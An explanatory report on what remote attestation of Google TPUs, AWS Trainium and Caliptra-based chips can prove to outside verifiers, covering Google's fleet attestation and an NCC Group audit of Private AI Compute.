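# What Google TPUs, AWS Trainium and Caliptra-based AI chips can prove to an outside verifier

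## How attestation works and who can check it

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Google designs accelerators called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), designs ones called Trainium. Both companies install these chips in their own data centres and rent out time on them, so the chip's designer usually also runs the machine, approves its firmware and controls the building. Caliptra is an open-source design for a small security block that chip makers can build into their own processors and accelerators.

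In remote attestation, hardware in a distant machine signs a statement about the firmware or software the machine has loaded, and another party checks the signature and the contents. TPUs, Trainium chips and Caliptra-based chips all contain, or sit next to, hardware that can sign such statements. Who can check them depends mostly on who may send a request, who holds the list of approved software, and whose certificate is at the top of the certificate chain. An outside verifier is any party other than the machine's operator, such as a customer, an auditor or a regulator.

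### From boot to verdict

Attestation begins when a machine powers on. The first code to run computes a cryptographic hash of the next piece of code, records the hash, and only then starts that code. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the code changes, and the recorded hash is called a measurement. The earlier code has to take the measurement because a program that is already running could report a false hash of itself.

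*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard description of attestation. It is published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's protocol standards body. In its three-layer example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. The bootloader must not be able to alter what the read-only code recorded about it. The kernel could also measure an application, which would add a third set of measurements, but it is not required to.

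Nothing measures the read-only code that runs first when the chip boots. This code is a root of trust, which means everyone has to assume it works correctly because they rely on it to check everything else.

The device then signs its measurements with a private key, and the signed measurements are the evidence. The signature also covers a nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good answer, change the firmware and keep replaying the saved answer.

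A nonce is a number that the verifier chooses and the device includes in what it signs. It shows that the device made the signature after the verifier chose the number, but it does not show when the measurements were taken. They may date from a boot many weeks earlier, and Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still correct. If an attacker breaks into the running kernel, the hashes from boot do not change.

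Next the verifier checks the certificate chain. The manufacturer has signed a certificate for the device's public key, another certificate authenticates the manufacturer's key, and so on up to a root certificate that the verifier trusts. A valid chain shows that the signature came from a key the manufacturer recognises as belonging to a genuine device, but it doesn't show what software the device is running.

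The chain also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracts it can sign whatever evidence they like. If the factory generates the key outside the device and copies it in, the key needs protection at every step. Having the device generate its own key avoids much of that problem, but someone must still make sure that the factory certifies the right public key. This matters more than usual with a cloud company's own chip, because one company may oversee the factory process, own the device and hold the root certificate.

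Finally, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes it expects from approved firmware and software. It can't identify software from a hash alone, so it needs a list of hashes for approved releases to tell which one the machine booted. If the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets the same hash, the verifier can also find out what that release does by reading the code.

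### Attester, verifier and relying party

In the RATS architecture, the attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier checks that evidence against reference values and a policy, then issues a signed verdict called an attestation result. The relying party uses the result to make a decision, such as whether to send confidential data to the machine.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two common ways to route evidence and results. In the passport model, the attester sends evidence to the verifier, receives a result and shows that result to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier it trusts and receives the result. A relying party can also act as the verifier.

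Most relying parties do not appraise evidence themselves. Evidence can be so complex that it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to do so, according to the draft standard format for reference values in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. Using a verifier's attestation results is also simpler, because the relying party only has to trust that verifier's key and does not need to handle certificates from every hardware vendor.

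An attestation result is weaker than evidence for an outsider because it may be only a yes or no. Anyone with the evidence can apply a policy and reach a verdict, but nobody can recover the evidence from the verdict. Suppose an operator finds a security hole in a firmware release, doesn't have time to replace it everywhere, and sets its verifier to keep accepting that release. The results would stay positive, but an outsider with the evidence would see the hash of the faulty release and could object.

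As a partial remedy, the relying party can accept the verifier's verdicts only after the verifier has attested to its own software. This helps if the outsider can appraise the verifier's evidence, which raises the same questions about the verifier's machine.

How much attestation proves depends on who the verifier is. The architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles, and a cloud company that designs its own accelerators can hold nearly all of them: it makes the device, vouches for the device's key, supplies the reference values, writes the policy and runs the verifier. This arrangement is sensible for defending the fleet against intruders or a tampered supply chain, since the company has good reason to want accurate results. It offers little to an outsider who doubts the company itself. For that outsider, a signed result is close to a promise from the company, although signing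 a false result could embarrass the company if the truth came out later.

### TPM, TEE, DICE and SPDM

Several pieces of technology recur in the descriptions of these machines.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip, or a virtual device that imitates one, that stores boot measurements and signs them on request. The measurements go into Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), which software can extend but cannot overwrite. When software extends a register, the new value is the hash of the old value joined to the new measurement, *PCR′ = H(PCR ‖ m)*, so the final value depends on every measurement and on their order. Birkholz and colleagues point out that another component has to supply the TPM with measurements, so the verifier has to trust that component too.

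A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. It suits a customer who wants to use a rented machine without trusting its operator. Many TEEs have no reliable internal clock, which is one reason verifiers send nonces instead of asking for a timestamp.

The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is for devices that have no TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* defines a value that the hardware derives from a secret unique to the device and a hash of the first mutable code it runs. If that code changes, so do the value and any keys the device computes from it. Caliptra derives its keys this way.

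The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard that lets one component request another's certificates and signed measurements. DMTF, an industry association for systems management, maintains the standard and published version 1.4.0 in May 2025 (*Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025). Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) describe the usual exchange. One component sends a challenge to establish the other's identity, then requests its measurements, after which the two can set up an encrypted channel. The messages can travel over PCIe, the bus that connects add-in cards to a server's processor. A Trusted Computing Group specification, last updated in September 2025, covers how to join the attestation of a DICE device to that of an SPDM endpoint.

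### A server with several roots of trust

An accelerator sits in a server with a host, the general-purpose processor that boots an operating system, loads the job and passes work to the accelerators. The host may have a TPM or a TEE, and each accelerator may have a small security processor with its own read-only code, key and certificate. When they do, the server has several roots of trust, and a verifier who gets good evidence from one learns nothing about the others.

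The RATS architecture calls a machine of this kind a composite device. The standard example is a large network router, in which every slot measures its own boot but only the main slot can communicate with the outside. The main slot, as lead attester, collects evidence from the other slots and forwards all of it along with its own. It can also appraise the other slots' evidence itself and send only the verdicts, in which case the RATS architecture calls it an inside verifier. An AI server fits this description, with the host as the main slot and the accelerators as the other slots.

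An outside verifier may be unable to query a component even if it supports attestation. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, for example, documents how to query attestation targets through the management controller of a DPU, a network card with its own processor. One command fetches a component's certificate chain, and another returns signed measurements for a 32-byte nonce that the caller supplies. The cryptography would allow anyone to be the verifier, but the example commands log in to the management controller as root with a password, and in a rented data centre the operator holds that password.

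Only the operator's own systems can request or judge fleet-internal evidence, while a customer can request customer-checkable evidence and verify it against a published root certificate. Both kinds may use identical hardware and signatures. To make fleet-internal evidence customer-checkable, the operator may need only to provide an interface and publish some files, although it may have reasons to withhold both.

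### Five questions to put to any scheme

Claims about attestation are easier to compare after they have gone through the same questions.

1. **Can an outsider request the evidence with their own nonce?** If the operator chooses the nonce, or passes along a stored report, the outsider cannot rule out a replay.
2. **Is the root certificate public?** An outsider who lacks it can check that a signature matches some key, but has no ground for believing that the key belongs to a real chip of the stated type.
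3. **Are reference values published?** A customer who receives authentic hashes and no list to compare them with can notice when the hashes change, and that is about all.
4. **Does the evidence cover the accelerator as well as the host?** Training happens mostly on the accelerators, while the older and better-developed attestation standards grew up around the host.
5. **Does it include anything about the workload?** Boot measurements stop at the firmware or the kernel unless someone has arranged to extend them. The training code, the data and the model arrive afterwards.

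Operators have a stronger case for refusing the question about reference values than any of the others. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attestation data can tell an attacker which machines run a weak version of the firmware, and they recommend considering the confidentiality of reference values and appraisal policies. An operator can cite this in good faith. However, the advice suits a company guarding its own network, where verifier and operator are on the same side, much better than it suits an outside check of that company. Under a compromise, such as disclosure to an auditor bound to secrecy, the customer has to rely on the auditor's word instead of checking the values directly.

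### One host, four accelerators

For example, a server might have four accelerators and one host with a TPM. Each accelerator has its own root of trust and can sign measurements, but only the operator's management network can reach it. A customer sends the host a fresh nonce and gets back the nonce and a set of PCR values under one signature. The certificate chain ends in the manufacturer's published root, and the PCR values match the published ones for a specific firmware release and kernel.

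The customer knows that a genuine TPM signed these values after the customer chose the nonce. If the first code to run on the host recorded accurate measurements, the customer also knows that the host booted the approved firmware and kernel. An operator who swapped in a different kernel before boot could not have produced this answer without breaking the TPM or stealing its key.

The customer learns nothing about the accelerators from this exchange. The answer would be the same if all four ran approved firmware, if one ran altered firmware that copied every model it handled, or if someone had removed two of them the day before. A customer with a job on the machine can infer from the job's speed that some accelerators are at work, but not what firmware they run. The exchange also does not identify the job. Of the five questions, this server passes those about the nonce, the root certificate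 and the reference values, and fails those about the accelerators and the workload.

Suppose the operator adds a program to the host that challenges each accelerator over SPDM, compares the replies with a list of approved values and reports "four of four approved". The host is then acting as an inside verifier. If the host measured the program and its list before starting the program, and the customer can read the source, the report is nearly as good as evidence, because the customer knows what code produced the result and what standard it applied. If the program or the list was not measured, the operator can make the program report anything the operator wants.

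Or the host could forward the accelerators' signed replies unchanged, each made over the customer's nonce. The customer then checks five signatures and needs the accelerators' root certificate and reference values as well as the host's. But the host might have passed the nonce to four well-maintained accelerators in a different rack and returned their replies, while the job runs on the four attached to it. Birkholz and colleagues say a sound scheme must prevent this by binding evidence to the environment it describes, so that nobody can substitute claims from a more trustworthy one. In a composite device, the lead attester is responsible for producing evidence about the layout of the whole. So even with direct evidence from each accelerator, the customer still relies on measured host software, or on some hardware link between host and accelerator, to know which accelerators replied.

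### How much frontier AI runs on these chips

A discussion of attestation for large-scale AI can no longer cover only Nvidia's processors, as it could a few years ago. Anthropic is the most visible example. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that the company trains its Claude models on a mix of Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia chips.

The contracts are large enough that the industry measures them in gigawatts of electrical power. In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would secure up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity to train and run its models, and would spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. The same month Anthropic agreed with Google and the chip company Broadcom on further TPU capacity from 2027. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*, citing CNBC, puts this at 3.5 GW, on top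 of an October 2025 plan for up to a million TPUs and more than 1 GW. Together these come to about 9.5 GW, which is a ceiling on future supply. The installed capacity is smaller, but it includes Project Rainier, the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic, which contains more than a million Trainium2 chips according to ITPro's *What is AWS Trainium?*.

Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, public since October 2026, also lists the sums it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports these as at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon through 2036, with another $125 to $150 billion expected for TPU capacity that Google and others will deliver between 2028 and 2031. An updated prospectus raises the total for data centres to $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic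 discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which cites Fortune. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also reports deals worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia processors that SpaceX owns.

How much of this is training is harder to establish. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third to serving customers. The split on TPUs or Trainium alone may differ. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude and for reinforcement-learning rollouts, the stage of training in which a model produces attempts for later scoring. They add that Trainium was long a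 poor fit for research training, where model designs change often. OpenAI has committed to about 2 GW of Trainium capacity, which Amazon links to services for running AI agents and to "other advanced workloads", which may or may not include training.

The mix of chips matters as much to an outside verifier as the volume. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built a software layer that distributes its workloads across Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD chips. Attestation on one kind of chip therefore covers only the share of the work that runs on that kind.

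It is also becoming less safe to assume that a chip's designer operates it. Anthropic has started to lease data-centre capacity that partner firms will manage, and a newly created company is to buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon is testing Trainium in data centres other than its own. This separation helps an outside verifier, because a designer that does not run the machine can vouch for it more independently. But the new operator has physical possession of the hardware, which allows attacks on the chip and its keys that no certificate chain will reveal.

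## Google's account of attestation inside its own fleet

Google has published several descriptions of how it checks the firmware of its data-centre machines. The fullest, *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024), covers servers with several roots of trust, so it applies at least in outline to a host with TPUs attached.

Documents like this are good evidence of what Google meant to build, because they are specific enough for an auditor or a former employee to contradict, and a false account would embarrass the company. But they contain no records of particular machines. A reader can't learn from them whether a given TPU passed a check on a given day, or what share of the fleet is checked.

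### The Titan chip

Google has designed several generations of Titan, a small security microcontroller, since 2014. According to Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025), Titan sits between a processor and the flash memory that holds its boot firmware, so it can measure every byte of that firmware before the processor runs any of it. The processor may be a server's CPU, a machine-learning accelerator, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer the operator uses to control the server remotely. Google's engineers report in *A Vendor-Agnostic Root of Trust for Measurement* that they also tried this arrangement on a network card.

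When the power comes on, Titan holds the processor in reset and runs code from its own read-only memory. This code tests Titan's memory, checks the signature on Titan's firmware and mixes the identity of that firmware into Titan's keys. The firmware then checks the signature on the processor's boot firmware. Titan blocks access to the flash and keeps the processor in reset until this check succeeds. Once started, the processor can measure whatever it loads next and send the measurements to Titan. Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, because Google can identify the code on the machine from the first instruction onwards.

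Google certifies each Titan's key at the factory, in a secure, unoccupied room with four cameras. Each new chip generates its own secret, burns it into fuses and derives a key pair from it. Another Titan chip in the test equipment, which Google calls a Scribe, signs a record of the new chip's public key without access to the secret. Google stores the record in a database and checks a Titan's public key against it when a server joins the production network. Verifying that a Titan is authentic therefore depends on Google's own records.

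In a companion page on boot integrity, Google (2024) explains how machines use Titan's measurements. Each machine has a key pair with a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check one another's certificates before exchanging traffic. Google encrypts the private key under a policy that names the firmware and kernel the machine should boot. Titan decrypts the key only if the measurements from the current boot satisfy the policy, so a machine with the wrong kernel cannot join its cluster.

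Google describes this as implicit attestation, meaning that a machine that can use its credential must have booted approved software. Other machines receive a working credential but no list of measurements. A third party who saw the same credential would have only Google's certificate to appraise.

Google can also recover when the faulty code is Titan's own firmware. Titan firmware with version number *X* can obtain the chip's keys for all versions up to *X* but not for later ones. After fixing a serious flaw, Google issues new credentials that only the key for version *X* + 1 can decrypt, and a chip still running version *X* cannot obtain that key.

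### Roots of trust inside the chip package

Titan is a separate chip on the board, so the wires between it and the processor are exposed. Google's threat model includes an attacker who taps those wires to obtain a machine's decrypted credential. To make this harder, Google has been moving towards roots of trust inside the processor's package.

The change is part of Titanium, Google's name for the security hardware in its data centres and the services that depend on it. In *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, Google (2024) lists six components:

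- a Caliptra root of trust for each chip package
- Titan chips
- offload processors that encrypt stored data and network traffic
- custom motherboards with few connectors for an attacker to use
- Confidential Computing enclaves, which are TEEs
- backend services divided by region, to contain a break-in

Google writes that Caliptra provides attestation and a unique identity for each package, and lists CPUs, GPUs and TPUs as examples of chips whose firmware Caliptra covers. Caliptra also measures the settings that enable debugging interfaces and reports them to Google's control plane, the internal services that manage the fleet. These settings matter because someone with debugging access to a chip can read almost anything on it.

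Google does not specify there which TPU generations contain Caliptra. More than a year later, Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which describes a service that runs Gemini models on users' private data, reported that the company had extended Titanium to TPU hardware starting with Trillium, the sixth generation. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google built Trillium mainly for inference and that the next TPU for large-scale training was Ironwood. It also reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 on TPU v5p. If the extension did start with Trillium, the accelerators that trained Gemini 2.5 predate it, although their hosts may well have had Titan chips.

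Most public information about Ironwood's own root of trust comes from slides that Google presented in August 2025 at Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers. In *Ironwood*, Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025) list an integrated root of trust (iROT) with hardware support for secure boot and for secure testing and debugging. They call confidential computing a key requirement for internal and cloud customers who train and serve language models.

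The slides also list support for PCIe Data Object Exchange, a mailbox through which a device and its host can pass structured messages, and Component Measurement and Authentication, which applies SPDM to PCIe devices. With both, a host could query an Ironwood chip through a public standard, but the slides do not cover whether Google's software does this or who may see the responses. They also do not identify the iROT as Caliptra, though the Titanium description makes that plausible.

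There is little independent confirmation of Google's account. ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) covers the same slides and says that Ironwood is not available to look at outside Google.

Google's later technical accounts add little about attestation. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the memory, networking and arithmetic of the TPU 8t and 8i in detail but does not mention attestation. The review of five TPU generations by Jouppi and colleagues does not mention it either. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) reports that another system, the TPU 8tx, has AMD hosts and hardware for confidential computing, but that key security details are unpublished. The attestation page from May 2024 therefore remains the most detailed public account of the procedure,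 although Google warns there that its systems may have changed since.

### How the scheduler checks a machine

Google uses the term "disaggregated machine" for a server with several roots of trust. In its example, one root measures what booted on the CPU and another what booted on a network card. The verifier is the job scheduler, the service that assigns work to machines.

When technicians assemble or repair a machine, Google's control plane creates a hardware model, a record of the roots of trust the machine should contain. It also tracks which software the machine should run and which root of trust should measure each part. From this information it generates a policy for that one machine, signs it and stores it on the machine.

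| Field in the policy | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Root certificate, for each root of trust | Validates the signatures from that root |
| Unique hardware identity, for each root | Distinguishes this unit from others of the same model |
| Firmware identity, for each root | Gives the version that the root itself should run |
| Expected measurements, for each boot stage | Serve as reference values for the reply |
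| Name of each root | Identifies the root within the machine |
| Link to a physical location, for each root | Tells the automated repair systems which part is at fault |
| Signature on the whole policy | Shows that an authorised Google system issued it |
| Revocation serial number | Lets Google cancel the policy and prevent its reuse |

Before assigning work to a machine, the scheduler fetches the policy from that machine. The policy is signed, so the machine cannot alter it without breaking the signature. The machine could still present a genuine old policy that matches its outdated firmware, so the scheduler also checks the policy against its local copy of a revocation list.

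The scheduler then challenges each root of trust with a fresh nonce. The management controller passes each challenge to the right component over PCIe, USB or another internal connection, and returns the signed reply. Google relies on the controller only to carry these messages. It cannot forge a reply because it does not hold the signing keys.

For each reply, the scheduler checks that the certificate chain ends in the root certificate given in the policy, that the hardware and firmware identities match, and that the nonce is the one it sent. It then compares the measurements with the policy.

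If a host passed the nonce to accelerators in another rack, the replies would carry the wrong hardware identities and fail the check. This protection depends on the hardware model behind the policy, so anyone who could change that model and get a new policy signed could make the substitution pass.

If everything matches, the machine receives short-lived credentials, which a job needs to use Google's networked services in any meaningful way. If something does not match, repair systems receive an alert and try to reinstall the machine's software. The machine gets no customer jobs until it passes. Google writes that most failures come from bugs in software updates rather than attacks, so when failures rise during an update, its systems stop the update and alert engineers.

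Passing attestation shows that the machine booted the software Google built for it, but not that the software is free of flaws or hidden functions. Google cautions that software attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software.

The timing of the check also limits what it can prove. Google performs it at set points, including just before it schedules work. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy indicate in a chart of power use that a large training job can run for months. Google does not say in this account whether it challenges machines again during a job. Without a new challenge, the evidence may be months old by the time the job ends.

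### Scale, availability and repair

Google gives practical reasons for this design. Jouppi and colleagues report that each Ironwood supercomputer has 9,216 TPUs and 2,304 hosts. If every TPU and every host had exactly one root of trust, a job using the whole supercomputer would need 11,520 valid replies before it could start.

With this many hosts, even a low failure rate makes it likely that some will fail. If a faulty update gave each host an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing its check, the chance that all 2,304 hosts would pass is 0.999^2304, or about 10%. Google can work around a few failed hosts because optical switches let the scheduler assemble a job from blocks of 64 chips anywhere in the supercomputer. Running four jobs of 2,048 chips each, for example, leaves 16 blocks spare. Someone still has to repair the failed hosts, and in a system this large it makes sense to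 automate that work.

For availability, Google keeps the policy on the target machine, ships the public keys with the verifier's operating system, and sends out revocation lists in advance. If the scheduler had to query a central database for every policy, an outage of that database could stop Google from starting jobs. In the abstract of a talk on the framework, Jeff Andersen, a Google engineer who worked on Titan, names scalable recovery from firmware vulnerabilities as a main goal, along with spreading the engineering effort over many kinds of hardware.

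Customers benefit from this attestation even though they never see the evidence. For example, when a customer gives up a rented physical server, Google fully power-cycles the machine and confirms its measurements before the next customer gets it. This guards against firmware altered by the previous customer.

The Titanium description lists rogue insiders with physical or logical access and external attackers with logical access. It does not list a decision by Google to run different firmware. The scheduler's check could not detect such a decision, because it compares each machine with Google's intentions. If those change, the control plane issues a new policy, and machines that follow it pass.

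### What an outside verifier receives

All of this evidence is internal to Google's fleet. In the published procedure, Google's scheduler supplies the nonce, and Google says it obtains measurements through internal APIs. Google describes no way for a customer, auditor or regulator to send a challenge to a machine.

Google recommends that each root of trust have a certificate chain that ends with its manufacturer. An outside manufacturer could publish its root certificate for anyone to use. Google both designs and operates Titan, and its systems rely on an internal registry. An outsider who somehow obtained a machine's policy would find a root certificate for every component, but Google signs the policy and so decides which roots count as genuine.

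Google also keeps the reference values to itself. It confirmed this for its newer TPU service in November 2025, when it wrote that machines receive workload credentials only after a check against "internal reference values". Google has a stronger security reason to keep each machine's policy secret than to withhold a list of hashes of approved releases, because the list would not reveal which machine runs which release.

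The strongest part of the design is that it covers the accelerator. The scheduler can challenge every root of trust in a server, and Ironwood has one on the chip. But Google's worked example has a network card where an AI server would have TPUs, so applying the design to TPUs is an inference from several documents. This inference is reasonable because Google names TPUs in its description of Titanium and later extended the architecture to them.

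The evidence does not identify the workload, which reaches the machine only after the check. Google has separate controls over which programs may run in its data centres, but the policy has no field for the training code, the data or the model. Google could use its own scheduling records to connect a job to an attested machine, but an outsider would have to trust those records.

### Proposals for open interfaces

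Google engineers Fenner and Andersen write that only Google's infrastructure can use Titan's special features, through proprietary APIs, and that this causes trouble when Google wants to bring in off-the-shelf hardware. They proposed additions to the TPM standard that, combined with DICE, would give other manufacturers' chips similar abilities. Google contributed to features in version 1.83 of the TPM specification that let a TPM attest to its own firmware, and has implemented them on its latest Titan chips.

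Google also published draft formats under the name *PINT (Platform Integrity)*. They include a lightweight version of SPDM, a file header that describes how a root of trust should measure a firmware image, and proposals for Redfish, DMTF's standard interface for managing servers. Google archived the repository in April 2024, but the company's attestation page, dated a month later, still directs readers to it.

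Some of Google's work went into projects that other companies use. In February 2024 OpenBMC, an open-source project for management-controller firmware, accepted a design from a Google engineer for SPDM attestation through Redfish. *add designs/redfish-spdm-attestation.md* (Sun, 2024) proposes a single interface that lets a user authenticate a device and check the integrity of its firmware. NVIDIA documents a similar interface for its DPUs.

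An interface of this kind could carry a customer's nonce as easily as an operator's, but Andersen gives a narrower purpose, writing that Google contributed to SPDM and Redfish "to enable platform operators to directly verify attestations" from many kinds of roots of trust. For a TPU in a Google data centre, the platform operator is Google.

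## An outside audit of attested TPUs in Google's Private AI Compute

Google's Private AI Compute lets phones send personal data to Gemini models in the cloud when a feature needs a larger model than the phone can run. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, names two features that used it at launch: Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app, which summarises transcripts. Yagnik, a Google vice president, promises that nobody except the user can access the data, "not even Google". Fleet attestation cannot support that promise by itself, because Google's systems request and check all the evidence.

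Google hired NCC Group, a security consultancy, to review the service. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), published on launch day, 11 November 2025, gives an outside account of Google's attested TPUs. The service only runs trained models, so the review does not cover training.

### From the phone to the TPU

Servers with ordinary processors handle most of a request, and TPUs run the model. The ordinary servers do their work inside enclaves (another name for TEEs), using AMD's SEV-SNP technology. For the TPUs, Google built a "hardened TPU platform", which starts with the Trillium generation and relies on TPU hardware called the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Google says the platform's protection is comparable to that of a typical TEE. Only attested workloads run there, and nobody can open a command shell on a machine. Google does not explain how the Titanium Intelligence Enclave isolates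 data.

Before sending a request, the phone needs a token for a relay, run by Cloudflare or Fastly, that hides the phone's internet address. Google's token server sends the phone a nonce. The phone signs a fresh certificate chain containing that nonce, using a certificate that its manufacturer installed. The token server checks the chain and confirms that the phone has not made too many requests. It then signs a token without seeing its contents, so Google cannot later match the token to the phone that asked for it.

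The phone opens an encrypted session with the front-end server through the relay. The front-end server runs in an AMD enclave. The phone's software already contains a public key for the service. Keystore, an internal Google service, holds the matching private key and uses it on the front-end server's behalf only if the server presents an authorisation token from Borg Prime, the service that manages all tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issues this token after using the server's attestation report to check that the server is running the expected software inside a genuine enclave.

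The front-end server then forwards the request to an orchestration pipeline, which chooses a TPU platform. Each internal server generates a key pair when it starts, attests to Borg Prime and receives a signed, time-limited token for its public key. When two servers connect, they check each other's tokens. The model servers on TPUs do the same, but their attestation starts from a Titan chip. Another set of enclaves filters the model's answer for copyrighted text and other policy violations before it reaches the phone.

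| Connection | Who attests | Who judges the evidence | What the other side receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone to token server | Phone | Token server | The phone's certificate chain |
| Phone to front-end server | Phone | Front-end server | Evidence about the device and the app |
| Front-end server to phone | Front-end server | Borg Prime | Proof that the server can use a key in Keystore |
| Between internal servers, including those with TPUs | Both servers | Borg Prime | A token that Borg Prime has signed |

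Google's systems check the evidence in every row. Google calls the session between the phone and the front-end server mutual attestation, but the server receives much more information than the phone does. The server checks the device's state and the app's integrity. In NCC Group's description, the phone relies on a key and on Google's promise about when Keystore will use that key.

### Borg Prime as gatekeeper

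NCC Group calls Borg Prime "the central gatekeeper". In RATS terms, Borg Prime is the verifier and its token is an attestation result. Keystore relies on that result, and the phone relies on Keystore. The phone receives neither the evidence nor the result, so it would not detect it if Borg Prime began to approve different software.

NCC Group explains how Google could exploit this. Google would write a modified front-end server that sends a copy of each user's data to another system, and Borg Prime would issue the modified server a fraudulent token. Keystore would then decrypt sessions for that server as usual. The public key on the phone would be the same, and the feature would work normally.

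In that case, only the relay would still protect the user, because Google would have the data but not the IP address it came from. Google and the relay company could defeat this protection by working together, which NCC Group thinks is most likely to happen under a court order. The data itself may also identify the user, as an email usually does.

The design gives much better protection against a single dishonest employee. An administrator who controls the software underneath an enclave cannot read the data inside it. To extract data, an attacker has to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google manages each under separate procedures meant to stop any one insider. NCC Group concludes that Google has "robustly limited" the risk of exposure unless Google as an organisation decides to expose the data. Because of that exception, the audit does not support the words "not even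 Google" taken literally.

### The argument that users must trust the hardware maker

NCC Group considers it unavoidable that Google has this power. A model has to run on a physical chip, and the chip has to process the data unencrypted. Whoever designs and builds the chip could add a hidden channel that sends the data elsewhere, so the user has to trust the chip's maker, which for a TPU is Google.

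Two methods could in theory get around this. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. In multi-party computation, several providers each work on disguised data, and they can recover the original only if all of them, or a large share, collude. Both methods can handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature. According to NCC Group, modern AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks, so neither method is practical for it.

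The argument holds if the chip maker is dishonest. Attestation could not detect a hidden channel in the silicon even if every measurement were published, because they cover only firmware and software, and the maker supplies the key that signs them.

NCC Group then says that a centralised Borg Prime "fits well within that model", since users have to trust Google anyway. This step in the argument is weaker, because the two ways of cheating differ greatly in difficulty. Google would have to design a hidden channel into a TPU before manufacture, and the channel would leave a physical trace in every chip that contains it. Google could issue a fraudulent token with some new software and reverse the change the same day. Evidence that outsiders can check would make a fraudulent token much harder to use unnoticed, although it would do nothing about a hidden channel.

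The front-end server is the clearest example because AMD makes its processor. If the phone received the attestation report and checked it against AMD's root certificate, a modified server would produce an unfamiliar hash. Google would need AMD's help, a stolen key or a physical attack on the processor to hide the change. The TPU platform offers less independence, since Google makes both the TPU and the Titan chip that attests to it. Even so, Google would have to give an outsider a specific, signed false statement, which the outsider could keep. At present, a false approval would leave traces only inside Google.

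NCC Group expects outside verification to help against Google. It writes that Google's plans to attest verifiably to the server's software will probably make an attack detectable if a court order compels Google and a relay company to cooperate. Google already does something similar in its confidential federated analytics system, which computes statistics from users' devices. That system runs open-source software in AMD enclaves, and Google says that external parties can verify its privacy properties.

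Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which serves Apple devices, is a useful comparison because part of it is moving into Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that this part uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chips. Any component that an attacker could exploit to extract user data must rely on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, and Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries (the compiled programs that the machines run) and to let researchers use live machines in a research mode. Google Cloud says the two companies built an open-source host stack for independent inspection.

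Apple planned to phase in these protections during the summer of 2026, so some of this describes what Apple has committed to do. The system contains no TPUs, and its users still have to trust NVIDIA not to hide a channel in the GPU. But Google runs the data center while Apple decides which software its devices will accept, which shows that users can trust a chip maker with their data without letting the operator judge all the evidence.

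### What the consultants examined

Ten NCC Group consultants worked remotely for a total of 100 person-days:

- 21 days on the overall architecture, in April and May 2025
- 20 days on the cryptography of the encrypted sessions and of attestation between the front-end and internal servers
- 44 days on the relay, the software log, the rules for outgoing traffic and the front-end server's source code
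- 15 days on the public report

The two detailed stages ran from June to September and took 64 days in all. The hardened TPU platform was in scope as part of the architecture, but neither detailed stage lists its firmware or its root of trust. Google and NCC Group excluded the AMD SEV-SNP platform and the phone apps from the audit. The consultants also did not review the implementation of ALTS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between Google's servers. Most of their detailed work therefore concerned the software that handles attestation and user data, and they largely trusted the hardware that isolates the data and signs the reports.

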